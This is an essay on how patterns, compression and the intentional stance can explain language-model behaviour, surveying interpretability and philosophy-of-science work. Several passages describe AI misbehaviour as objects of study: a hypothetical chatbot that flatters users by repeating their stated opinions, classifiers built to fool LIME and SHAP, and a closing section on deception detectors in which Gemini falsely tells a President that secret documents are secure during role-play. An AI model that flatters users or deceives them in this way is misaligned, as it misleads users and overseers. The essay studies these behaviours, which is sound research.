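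Their main example is agreement between subject and verb. English speakers say "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", although the noun closest to the verb is singular. Suppose we combine 100 nouns in the position of "key" with 100 in the position of "cabinet", each in the singular or plural. This gives 40,000 sentence openings, and a list of the right verbs, "is" or "are", would take 40,000 bits. The rule that the verb agrees with the subject replaces the list with one sentence and a note of which 100 words are plural.

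Grammar is hard to see in a model's raw probabilities because these also depend on how common the words are. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower. To separate grammar from word frequency, researchers compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the same words. In one test, GPT-2 gave the correct verb form the higher probability every time after plural subjects and 79 per cent of the time after singular ones, while people produced the correct form 85 per cent of the time.

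Suppose GPT-2 made errors at the same rates on our 40,000 beginnings. Correcting the rule's predictions would then take about 15,000 bits, still far fewer than listing the model's choices would take. The rule would therefore be a real but noisy pattern in the model's behaviour.

A model might pass such tests by memorizing common phrases. To rule this out, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on text in which every verb was next to its subject. When they tested the models on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the models gave a higher probability to the verb that agreed with "key", although a rule that verbs agree with the nearest noun would have fit the training text equally well.

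The models' internal representations are less clear-cut. In BERT, for instance, researchers found activations that represent being a subject as a matter of degree, with the subjects of passive sentences less subject-like than those of active ones. Futrell and Mahowald don't think this makes the category of subject unreal. They borrow Dennett's example of aliens who can predict people's movements from atomic physics but have no idea that anyone wants coffee. The aliens' predictions would be accurate but extremely cumbersome, and an account of grammatical agreement that mentioned only activations would be cumbersome in the same way.

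Futrell and Mahowald also use compression to explain why language models work. A model that predicts the next token well must have found some shorter way of representing the text so far, and if grammar is a real pattern, it will help the model do this. They borrow Stephen Wolfram's comparison between the digits of pi and those of 3227/555, which is 5.8144144144… with 144 repeating. We can tell at once that the millionth decimal place of 3227/555 is 4, but finding a distant digit of pi takes a long calculation. A short program can produce the digits of pi too, so they aren't random by Chaitin's definition, and the comparison, like the Game of Life, is about how much computation a prediction takes.

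### Which level is the pattern at?

Nefdt and Ladyman (2026), in *The language of real patterns*, welcome the use of Dennett's idea but ask where these patterns are. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky look for them in people's minds, while language models learn from the text people produce. A model could capture the patterns in the text without sharing those in the writers' minds.

Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have reversed the levels by putting messy processes at the bottom and grammar at the top. In the Game of Life, the simple, exact rule is at the bottom and produces the complicated behaviour of gliders. By analogy, formal grammar might be the underlying rule that produces the messy statistics of actual speech.

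Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (April 2026) that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably no single thing in the brain that corresponds to this belief. We can still use the belief to predict what they would say. Futrell and Mahowald think grammatical categories work the same way.

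Another of Dennett's examples supports them on this point. He made a second set of pictures by an almost opposite process. He started with black dots that thinned out gradually from five centres, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots and gave them all the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although the process had no rule for drawing bars. The same short description can therefore fit data from a neat process that noise has blurred and data from a messy process that happens to produce neat results. Nefdt and Ladyman could still be right about people, but that depends on how the pattern arises, and grammar would be a real pattern either way. Their question about minds is harder, because two systems can share a pattern in their sentences and produce it very differently.

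In his commentary *Keeping it real* (2026), Raphaël Millière objects that the notion of a "real pattern" is very permissive, since many statistical regularities qualify, whereas a grammar describes how to build a sentence step by step. He wants a stronger claim about how models produce sentences, and proposes using interchange interventions to test whether a model carries out such steps. For example, researchers could copy the activations that seem to represent a plural subject into a run on a sentence with a singular subject, and check whether the verb changes from "is" to "are". He would also allow only fairly simple translations between the model's activations and the proposed steps, and would test those steps on new kinds of sentence.

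Futrell and Mahowald support these experiments but doubt that the answers will be as clean as Millière hopes. They cite Sutter and colleagues to warn that a very flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They also point out that brains are unlikely to contain a circuit that carries out a grammatical rule exactly, so it would be unreasonable to demand one from a language model.

Their doubts seem justified, but they don't undermine Millière's test, because an algorithm can be partly right about a network's internal steps. The results of the swaps are also data, so we can measure how much an algorithm shortens their description. Suppose researchers make 1,000 swaps and the model answers "is" after half of them and "are" after the rest. Listing the verbs takes 1,000 bits. If the algorithm predicts 90 per cent of them correctly, the corrections take about 469 bits. The algorithm then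 describes a real pattern in how the network responds to interventions, as long as stating the algorithm takes fewer than 531 bits.

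## Whether a pattern explains or only summarises

A short description of a system's behaviour doesn't always help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. The challenge to pattern-based explanation is this:

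1. A short description of a system's past behaviour helps us predict what it will do in similar cases.
2. Predicting behaviour is not enough to explain it, as barometers and exact copies of models show.
3. So a short description of behaviour explains it only if it does something more than support predictions.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions from users who state their opinion first, and 90 per cent of the users are right. The accurate chatbot always gives the right answer and the agreeable chatbot repeats the user's opinion nine times out of ten, so each agrees with 900 users. For either chatbot, "it agrees with users who state their opinion first" replaces a list of 1,000 bits with one sentence and about 469 bits of corrections. By Dennett's test, the sentence describes a real pattern in both.

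Suppose we reverse every stated opinion and ask the questions again. The agreeable chatbot changes most of its answers and still agrees with about 900 of the stated opinions. The accurate chatbot gives the same answers as before, so it now agrees with only 100. The users' opinions help explain the agreeable chatbot's answers but not the accurate chatbot's, even though the same short description fits both chatbots' original answers equally well.

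### Two black boxes

Knowing every detail of a system can also leave something unexplained. In Dennett's (1992) story *Two Black Boxes*, a copper wire connects box A, which has two buttons, a and b, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. Button a makes the red light flash and button b makes the green light flash, with roughly one exception in a billion. Scientists find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits through the wire, although they expected a simple signal, such as a low voltage for a and a high voltage for b.

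The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer running a huge program. They can trace how any particular string leads, through billions of operations, to a red or green flash. If they change a bit or two of the string on its way to box B, the amber light nearly always flashes. But they can't tell which light a new string will trigger without running the program on it, and they don't know what the strings that trigger the red light have in common.

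The builders then explain how the boxes work. Each builder had spent years filling a computer with facts about the world and rules for deriving more. Button a makes box A pick a sentence that is true according to its database and send it in English, coded as bits. Button b makes it send a false one. Box B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't correct English. With this explanation, anyone can make box B flash red by sending it the code for "Whales don't fly".

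Before the builders came, the scientists could explain each flash separately but not why button a always led to red. An interventionist could have told them that both the button and the string make a difference to the light. But changing single bits nearly always produces amber, so these experiments don't show which property of the string matters. The builders supplied the missing variable, which is whether the string encodes a true or a false sentence. We can then predict that changing "Nine is less than eight" to "Eight is less than nine" will turn green to red, and that replacing it with "New York is the capital of Spain" will leave the light green.

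Interventions can also correct the builders' explanation. If a baseball player breaks a record after the databases are finished, the sentence stating the old record becomes false but still produces a red flash. Changing the entry in box B's database would change the light, but changing the facts about baseball does not. Truth therefore predicts the light only because the builders put mostly true sentences into the databases. Dennett accepts a similar correction, suggesting that red strings are fairly short English sentences that are true according to box B.

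Even this rule has exceptions. Someone could send the sentence "This sentence has been sent fewer than 101 times", which would produce a red flash the first hundred times and a green one after that. Dennett thinks that an exact rule about the bits must exist but would be too complicated for anyone to use. He wrote the story in reply to some readers of "Real Patterns" who had taken him to mean that the contents of beliefs have no effects. It makes a strong case that tracing every circuit can leave a regularity unexplained. But the scientists in the story can ask the builders, whereas nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, so researchers have to find and test such variables themselves.

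### Covering many facts with few arguments

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, held that we explain facts by unifying them, which means deriving many conclusions from few patterns of argument. An argument pattern has blanks and instructions for filling them in. One for the chatbots is:

The user says that the answer to question Q is O.

The chatbot gives the answer that the user states.

So the chatbot answers O.

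Kitcher holds that an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the best way of organising everything we accept, where the best way is the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. This gives him an answer to the flagpole problem. We already explain the heights of poles, trees and buildings by how they came to be that tall. Deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding any conclusions, so the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height.

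The same reasoning applies to the chatbots. "The chatbot gives the right answer" covers all 1,000 of the accurate chatbot's answers, and also its answers to users who state no opinion. The agreement pattern covers only 900 and is unnecessary, so it does not explain them. Agreement is the better pattern for the agreeable chatbot. It covers 900 answers, while "the chatbot gives the right answer" covers about 820, because the chatbot repeats 810 right opinions and rejects about 10 wrong ones.

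Kitcher's theory therefore gives the correct result for both chatbots, at least for someone who knows the right answers. Someone who doesn't know them might find agreement the best available pattern for the accurate chatbot too. Kitcher could reply that the best organisation of our beliefs must also cover what happens when we reverse the opinions. That seems right, but then we need the results of interventions to apply the theory. Kitcher thought that our judgements about causes derive from our explanations, yet the accurate chatbot would keep its answers when we reversed the opinions, however we organised our beliefs.

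It is also doubtful that every explanation is a derivation. Kitcher discusses Michael Scriven's objection to Hempel, that people accept historical narratives as explanations without being able to derive the events they explain from general laws. The objection applies to Kitcher's own theory too. "The chatbot became agreeable because the people who ranked its answers liked being agreed with" could be a good explanation even if nobody can derive the chatbot's behaviour from it.

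### Patterns that make a difference

In *Patterns, Information, and Causation*, Holly Andersen (2017) treats causes and effects as patterns in a network of physical processes that carry and exchange conserved quantities such as momentum. A pattern usually remains the same when some of the physical details change. For example, a user's "yes" would be the same pattern if the chip stored it using slightly different voltages. Andersen therefore represents a pattern by all the detailed states in which it would be present, not only by the one that occurred.

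This explains what the scientists in Dennett's story lacked. Andersen calls a complete record of the lowest-level physical processes "Laplace's Pattern". It contains no false causes, but it leaves out most of the true ones because it doesn't show which details could have been different without changing the outcome.

Andersen proposes to measure causal connections with information theory. One measure is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another. If half of the right answers are "yes", then knowing a user's opinion saves 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per answer for either chatbot. If an experimenter instead chooses each stated opinion by tossing a coin, the mutual information falls to zero for the accurate chatbot and stays at 0.531 bits for the agreeable one.

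The measure can therefore separate the chatbots only after someone has intervened. Andersen accepts that information theory alone doesn't identify causes, and distinguishes relationships we can use to change things from those that only support predictions. By this standard, the agreement pattern is causal only in the agreeable chatbot.

Andersen also suggests choosing the level of description at which mutual information is highest. But a more detailed description never has less mutual information. For example, the exact wording of a user's opinion gives at least as much information about the chatbot's answer as the fact that the user said "yes". We should therefore choose the simplest description that reaches the maximum.

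Angela Potochnik also combines regularity with difference-making, but gives more weight to the people who want the explanation. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* argues that the causal facts alone don't settle what a good explanation should contain. Potochnik later described the view that explanations should give both a causal relationship and the range of circumstances in which it holds, and counted Woodward among those who share it. A causal pattern in this sense may have exceptions.

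On Potochnik's view, agreement with the user is a causal pattern in the agreeable chatbot but only a regularity in the accurate one. A full explanation would also give the pattern's scope, since the agreeable chatbot might defer to users about politics but not about arithmetic. The same event can also have different explanations for different people. A user may only need to know that stating an opinion changes the answer, while a developer may need to know which training examples rewarded agreement.

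Even a causal pattern doesn't explain every case that fits it. The agreeable chatbot answers partly at random, so it would have given the same answer in up to 100 of its 900 agreements even if the user had stated the opposite opinion. To find out whether the pattern explains a particular answer, we have to reverse the opinion in that conversation and keep the random numbers fixed, as with the review that got one "negative" label in 30 runs.

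### Explanations that are partly false

A short rule about a complicated system is usually false in some cases. This is a problem for anyone who uses a surrogate to explain a complex model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses the objection that surrogates only rationalise decisions, and gives what he considers its best version:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
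2. It doesn't always give the same output as the original.
3. If both of these are true of an explanation, it probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So surrogates probably don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientific models often have both of these faults. His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R a constant. The law ignores the space molecules take up and the attraction between them, so it becomes inaccurate at high pressure. But students who learn it still come to understand something about gases.

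Deliberate falsehoods of this kind are called idealisations. Fleisher gives three benefits. They make a model simple enough to understand, and they can mark something as unimportant by setting its effect to zero, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. They can also remove real influences that would hide the pattern of interest. For instance, biologists studying why vampire bats share food with hungry bats use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but leaving them out makes it easier to see how bats that share can benefit in the long run.

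Fleisher argues that surrogates can have the same benefits. In one case, researchers used a surrogate method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to study how a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME indicated that the classifier relied on snow in the background, which happened to appear in the training photographs of wolves. The surrogate worked quite differently from the classifier, but it revealed a serious fault.

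This is a good reply to anyone who rejects surrogates merely because they are false, but it doesn't show that a particular surrogate is inaccurate only in ways that leave the explanation sound. Fleisher accepts that successful uses may be rare at present, since different methods often pick out different features as the ones that mattered for the same decision.

### How LIME fits its surrogate

LIME explains one output at a time. It makes altered copies of the input, such as a photograph with some areas greyed out or a loan application with a different salary or level of debt, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the input, and reports the features with the largest effects in that equation.

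A two-word review is enough to show how this can go wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives "Not bad" a 60 per cent chance of being positive, and LIME makes copies by deleting words. Each deletion halves a copy's weight. The surrogate with the smallest weighted squared error is

chance of "positive" = 23 + 30 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0 × (1 if "bad" is present)

with all numbers in per cent. It gives these results:

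| Text | Weight | Chatbot's chance of "positive" | Surrogate's chance of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad | 4 | 60% | 53% |
| Not | 2 | 40% | 53% |
| Bad | 2 | 10% | 23% |
| No words | 1 | 50% | 23% |

The surrogate is fairly close for the original review and gets its label right. But it assigns no effect to "bad", although deleting that word lowers the chatbot's figure from 60 to 40 per cent and changes the label to "negative". Adding "bad" raises the figure by 20 points if "not" is present and lowers it by 40 points if it isn't. These effects cancel in the surrogate because the copies with "not" have twice the weight.

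The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which is reasonable at low pressure because the attraction hardly matters there. Here the zero is misleading, because "bad" does matter. We could fix this by treating "not bad" as a single feature, but only if we already suspected that the words work together.

### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not the problem, and asks how to tell useful idealisations from misleading ones. One of Sullivan's examples of a bad idealisation comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which saved computing time by treating nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could spread much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the health institute that built the model later removed the simplification.

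Sullivan's framework starts with the purpose of an explanation. Researchers then choose a kind of idealisation that suits the purpose, turn its standards into tests, and check that users understand what they are getting. Sullivan applies it to surrogates on the assumption that they aim at what the philosopher Michael Strevens calls minimalist idealisation, which distorts only things that make no difference to the outcome. Two possible tests are:

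- **The map test:** the surrogate gives the same output as the original model for every input.
- **The elimination test:** if we remove any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, the original model still gives the same output.

LIME's surrogate for "Not bad" fails both. It gives the wrong label for "Not", and removing the supposedly irrelevant word "bad" changes the chatbot's label.

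In practice, surrogates don't pass the map test. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Surrogates may not reliably pass the elimination test either. Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that relied mainly on one feature, but explanations from LIME and SHAP, another popular method, left that feature out. Sullivan concludes that these methods are at considerable risk of distorting things that make a difference.

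The map test seems too strict for LIME, which tries to match the original model only near one input. The elimination test is fairer because researchers can apply it to a single decision. But Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done this, so the case against LIME on this test is indirect. The test would also reject the vampire bat model, which leaves out things that matter. Rejecting such a model is reasonable if someone wants to know everything that affected a decision, but too demanding if they asked about only one influence and the surrogate describes it correctly.

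Counterfactual explanations, such as telling Mr Jones that a higher income would have got him the loan, can also mislead by leaving out the main reason for a decision. Sullivan points out that advising someone what to change is different from explaining why the model decided as it did. If the bank's model relied mostly on an applicant's race, advice limited to what Mr Jones can change wouldn't mention it. The advice could still be good, but the bank shouldn't present it as the reason for the refusal.

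As a remedy, Sullivan suggests using several methods together, since each may reveal something the others distort. For example, an attack that Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Using several methods may suit engineers checking a model, but it is less suitable for loan applicants, who may find conflicting explanations confusing. There is also no settled way of combining the explanations.

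### Requiring both compression and causes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, say that good explanations compress observations by using regularities in them. But they count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability only if it also traces a step-by-step causal chain through real parts of the model and makes falsifiable predictions. For example, one could sort a network's inputs into groups and predict the output for each input from a typical member of its group. This compresses the network's behaviour and is easy to test, but they reject it as a mechanistic explanation because it isn't causal.

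They compare valid explanations by their "virtues", features that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is being hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the value of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data, and k(E) is the complexity of E. Measured in bits, this quantity is the negative of the total description length in the minimum description length principle. An explanation is therefore hard to vary when no small change to it would reduce the total description length.

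Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to connect observations, much as Kitcher did, and they propose a way to measure this. They compare the probability that an explanation gives to all the data together with what we get by multiplying its probabilities for each observation:

co-explanation = log [P(all the data | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose that, under E, a chatbot either agrees with everyone or disagrees with everyone, with equal probability. If it agrees with ten users, each agreement has a probability of 1/2 under E, and the product of the ten probabilities is 1/1,024. But the probability of all ten agreements together is also 1/2. This joint probability is 512 times the product, so the co-explanation is 9 bits. The score would be the same whether the chatbot agreed because of the users' opinions or because both it and the users were right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need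 their causal requirement to distinguish these cases.

That requirement is stricter than Woodward's. Even for the agreeable chatbot, "it agrees with users who state their opinion first" is not a valid mechanistic explanation, because it gives no steps inside the network. The pattern still explains why the chatbot answered "yes" rather than "no" to a particular user. The steps are needed to explain how the user's opinion led to the answer.

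Methods for studying networks often provide only part of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi want from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the study of circuits highly for accuracy and causal content but poorly for connecting different behaviours, since researchers usually explain one circuit at a time. Induction heads are an exception. These parts of a language model help it continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, and models use them in many tasks, so one mechanism helps explain many behaviours.

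They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which test an explanation by using it to prove how often a network must be right. Running the network on every possible input always proves this, but the proof is very long. A good explanation makes a shorter proof possible. The hand-made network that compares two pairs of objects has 16 possible inputs, but once we have shown that it only matters whether the objects within each pair are the same, we need to check only four cases. A wrong explanation would not support the proof, and a needlessly complicated one would make it longer. In 2025, however, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

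## Beliefs and goals as patterns that explain AI behaviour

People who use chatbots tend to explain replies by citing beliefs and goals rather than circuits or proofs. A programmer might say that a chatbot suggested the wrong command because it thought she was using different software, or that it praised her code because it wanted to please her. Such explanations are short and often lead to correct predictions, but it is hard to tell whether a given one explains what the chatbot did or is only a manner of speaking.

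### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli illustrates them with Dennett's favourite example, a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, we would calculate how electrons flow through the computer's chips. From the design stance, we would work through its program. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and the position and wants to win. We then list the 20 or 30 legal moves, rank them from best to worst, and expect the computer to choose one of the top four.

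The intentional stance gives rougher predictions than the physical and design stances, but takes far less work. If a chess computer nearly always plays one of the best four moves out of 30, someone who can rank moves needs about three fewer bits to record each move it plays. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description, so the computer's beliefs and desires are a real pattern by his test. He asked for little more than this when he defined an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

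### When a goal explains an action

Different beliefs and desires can explain the same action. Suppose a chess computer gives up its queen. It may want to win and believe that the sacrifice leads to checkmate, or it may want to lose and believe that the sacrifice is a blunder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us predict the third. With animals, we can usually guess the desires, such as food or escape, and work out the beliefs from the actions. With a language model, we often know only the action, so many combinations of beliefs and desires fit equally well.

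Some goals are also too empty to explain much. Zerilli discusses a network that gives prisoners risk scores by reproducing patterns in its training data, and considers the worry that its only goal is to do what it does. If so, "it gave that score because it wanted to" would be true whatever score it gave. Zerilli replies that we still need to know the network's purpose to predict its output. That is true, but nearly all of the explanation then comes from the network's "beliefs".

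A goal explains an action better if the action would have been different without it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives two conditions that a mental state must meet to be the "difference-making cause" of an action:

1. Without the state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With the state, the person would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

For example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" explains why her arm went up, because without that intention she would have kept her arm down, and with it she would also have raised her arm in similar circumstances.

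A chess computer can give up its queen because it "wants" to win. Its program scores every position, and a programmer could make it try to lose by reversing the sign of the scores. Under Woodward's test, the goal of winning explains the sacrifice if the altered program keeps its queen and the original makes similar sacrifices in similar positions. Nobody writes a score like this into a language model, so researchers first have to find out what, if anything, plays the same role.

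We can test apparent attempts to deceive in a similar way. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe that it needs to go out, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, they think that a language model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice misleads her, but probably isn't trying to make her believe anything in particular.

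### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) presents a hard case for anyone who judges beliefs and goals by behaviour alone. *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) retells it. Suppose there are only finitely many sensible ways to begin a conversation, finitely many replies to each, and so on until the conversation ends. Programmers could then, in principle, give a machine a table containing a sensible reply to everything a person might say at every point. The machine would converse intelligently on any subject by looking up the conversation so far and printing the reply next to it.

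Nobody could build this machine. If a person had only 100 remarks to choose from at each turn, a table covering 41 turns would need 10⁸² entries, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He held that two systems could behave in exactly the same way, whatever anyone said to them, and still process information differently, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on that processing.

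The intentional stance works very well on this machine. Suppose its replies fit the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. We can predict that it will tell someone who wants to see the tower to fly to Paris, and will correct someone looking for the tower in Rome. But nothing inside the machine works as that belief would. The entry about flights and the entry about Rome are separate, so changing one doesn't change the other. To change the "belief", someone would have to rewrite every entry that depends on where the tower is.

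The entries agree with one another because the people who wrote them believed the tower is in Paris. Their belief is a structuring cause of the machine's replies, as the builders' plans were in Dennett's story of the two black boxes. Saying that the machine "believes the tower is in Paris" therefore summarises its replies well but does not explain well what produces them.

Real systems can fall between this machine and one with a separate internal state for each belief or goal. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches through possible continuations and often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can exploit this habit, but the program may not represent discovered attacks at all, because each one results from a separate search. In that case, saying that the program "likes discovered attacks" helps predict its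 moves but doesn't identify a cause, whereas saying that it "wants to win" refers to the scores that guide every search.

### How much does usefulness prove?

List accepts Dennett's method but not his definition. If we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, List counts this as evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On this view, the conversation of Block's machine is evidence that it has beliefs, but finding the table inside would show that this evidence was misleading.

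List is mainly interested in free will, which in his account requires a system to control its actions through its beliefs and goals. Whether a system does this depends on whether the best explanation of its behaviour always cites the underlying algorithm or sometimes cites its representations and goals. People usually influence one another more effectively with information and reasons than by interfering with neurons, which suggests that explanations of human behaviour should often cite beliefs and desires. Something similar seems true of chatbots, since telling one which software you use is a much easier way to correct its advice than changing its weights. But telling Block's machine which software you use would also correct its advice, so being easy to influence with reasons is not enough to show that a system controls its actions through beliefs and goals.

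Zerilli sets a lower standard for explanations, because their aim is to justify decisions to the people affected. A council that bans tall buildings can explain that it wants to protect nearby parks and believes the ban will do so, without describing what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks we should usually accept the same kind of explanation from a machine that takes a person's place, as long as it is brief and predicts the machine's decisions at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. It need not describe the machine's internal process. On this view, a machine's "belief" is whatever helps predict its behaviour in the way a belief helps predict a person's.

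For example, a network that assesses prisoners for parole might "believe" that people over 21 are high-risk if their offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and that well-behaved prisoners are low-risk. We can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 will get a low risk score. Zerilli points out that if the network instead linked Hispanic heritage with criminality, that "belief" would be enough for a prisoner to challenge the legality of a score.

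Zerilli's test for such reasons does not distinguish causes from correlates. It treats factors as having been at work in a decision if we could reliably predict the same outcome from them when events were replayed. A barometer reading would pass this test as an explanation of a storm. Zerilli cites a risk tool that used 137 variables, although researchers could predict its scores from two, age and number of previous convictions. The tool may have relied on those two facts, or they may only have accompanied the ones it relied on. A prisoner who contests a score needs to know which, and this can be tested by changing one fact in the file at a time.

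If reasons of this kind still hold under such changes, they are good enough for Zerilli's purpose. Deciding whether a score was fair would hardly depend on whether anything inside the tool works as a belief, since even a table of scores could be biased against Hispanic prisoners.

### What has to be inside

Grzankowski thinks behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent or understands anything. He mainly criticises a study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tests inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we credit the child with understanding partly because we know that children's brains resemble adults' brains. We have no such knowledge about GPT-4, and the huge amount of text it learned from may have contained the answers.

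Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators found that his success depended on whether the person asking knew the answer, so he was probably responding to unintended cues. As Grzankowski acknowledges, they discovered this through further experiments on his behaviour, without looking inside him. Better behavioural tests can therefore rule out many rival explanations, but not Block's machine, which is designed to give a suitable reply in every test.

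Grzankowski looks for internal states that affect behaviour because of what they mean. A soprano may shatter a glass by singing a word that means "love", but the same sound would have shattered the glass whatever the word meant. Dretske's theory describes how meaning could affect behaviour. When a rat learns to press a lever when a light is on, a brain state comes to cause pressing because it accompanies the light. According to Dretske, the state therefore represents the light, and this helps explain why the rat presses. Grzankowski thinks training could give a network's activations meaning in the same way.

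In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein also require a system with beliefs and desires to have internal representations, as well as stable tendencies to act. They argue that language models meet the first requirement on all the leading theories of representation. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, because its activations carry information about the board and changing those activations changes its moves. But Othello-GPT learned from random games and predicts legal moves, not good ones, so even if it represents the board, there is little reason to think it wants to win.

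The evidence about goals is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which are language models with access to tools. These agents can divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails, which looks very much like acting on beliefs and desires. But users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memory of earlier sessions. Small changes to a prompt can also make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

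They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a new agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. Such goals would have little invariance, though a goal that lasts for one game can still explain the moves in that game. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie all the outputs. This would explain more if it were true, but almost any output can look like an attempt to please someone. Researchers would need to test it on cases where pleasing the user and answering correctly require different outputs.

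Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosopher Martin Davies's concept of tacit knowledge to describe more precisely what a belief-like state inside a network might be. Tacit knowledge of a rule falls between storing the rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed ears and to a rule about slit pupils. It has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a common internal cause produces the outputs that the rule covers.

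Suppose a network completes sentences about tourist attractions. If it has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the same part of it helps produce "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and after "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". If it has memorised each sentence separately, as Block's machine would, there is no shared part. Both networks give the same answers, but researchers can tell them apart by intervening on them. Changing the shared part affects every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised sentence affects only that sentence.

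Budding finds preliminary evidence of such shared causes in work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited weights in the middle layers of GPT-J, an early language model. An edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for instance, should also make the model answer "Rome" to paraphrased questions without changing where it places other landmarks, and the edits usually worked this way. Budding also describes an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, after which the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. A belief should support inferences like this, unlike a set of separately memorised sentences.

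The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases and sometimes changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that editing other places in the network worked about as well, so the experiment doesn't show where the model stores a fact. Budding claims only that tacit knowledge is an internal structure that explains outputs, which Block's machine lacks. Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any fuller sense is left open. Budding's account covers facts and rules but doesn't explain what a goal inside a network would be.

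### The model or a character?

A model's apparent belief about where the Eiffel Tower is should not depend on who is asking, but many of its other apparent beliefs, and most of its apparent goals, change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered how to test deception detectors, which are methods for telling when an AI system is trying to mislead someone. Testing a detector requires clear examples of deception, and they argue that researchers don't yet have them.

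One prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House and that nobody else knows about a recent incident there. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It may have been trying to deceive the President, or it may have been writing a story about an agent who was, in which case the model itself wasn't lying to its reader.

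Two results support the second explanation. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered no. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it almost always dropped the character. The first result is weaker evidence, because the question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

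When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to call itself Gemini again. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so a general tendency to stay in character can't explain the result. The researchers think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie. This fits the evidence, but Gemini may instead have taken the statement that it was Qwen as an instruction, and followed it more persistently than an instruction to pretend.

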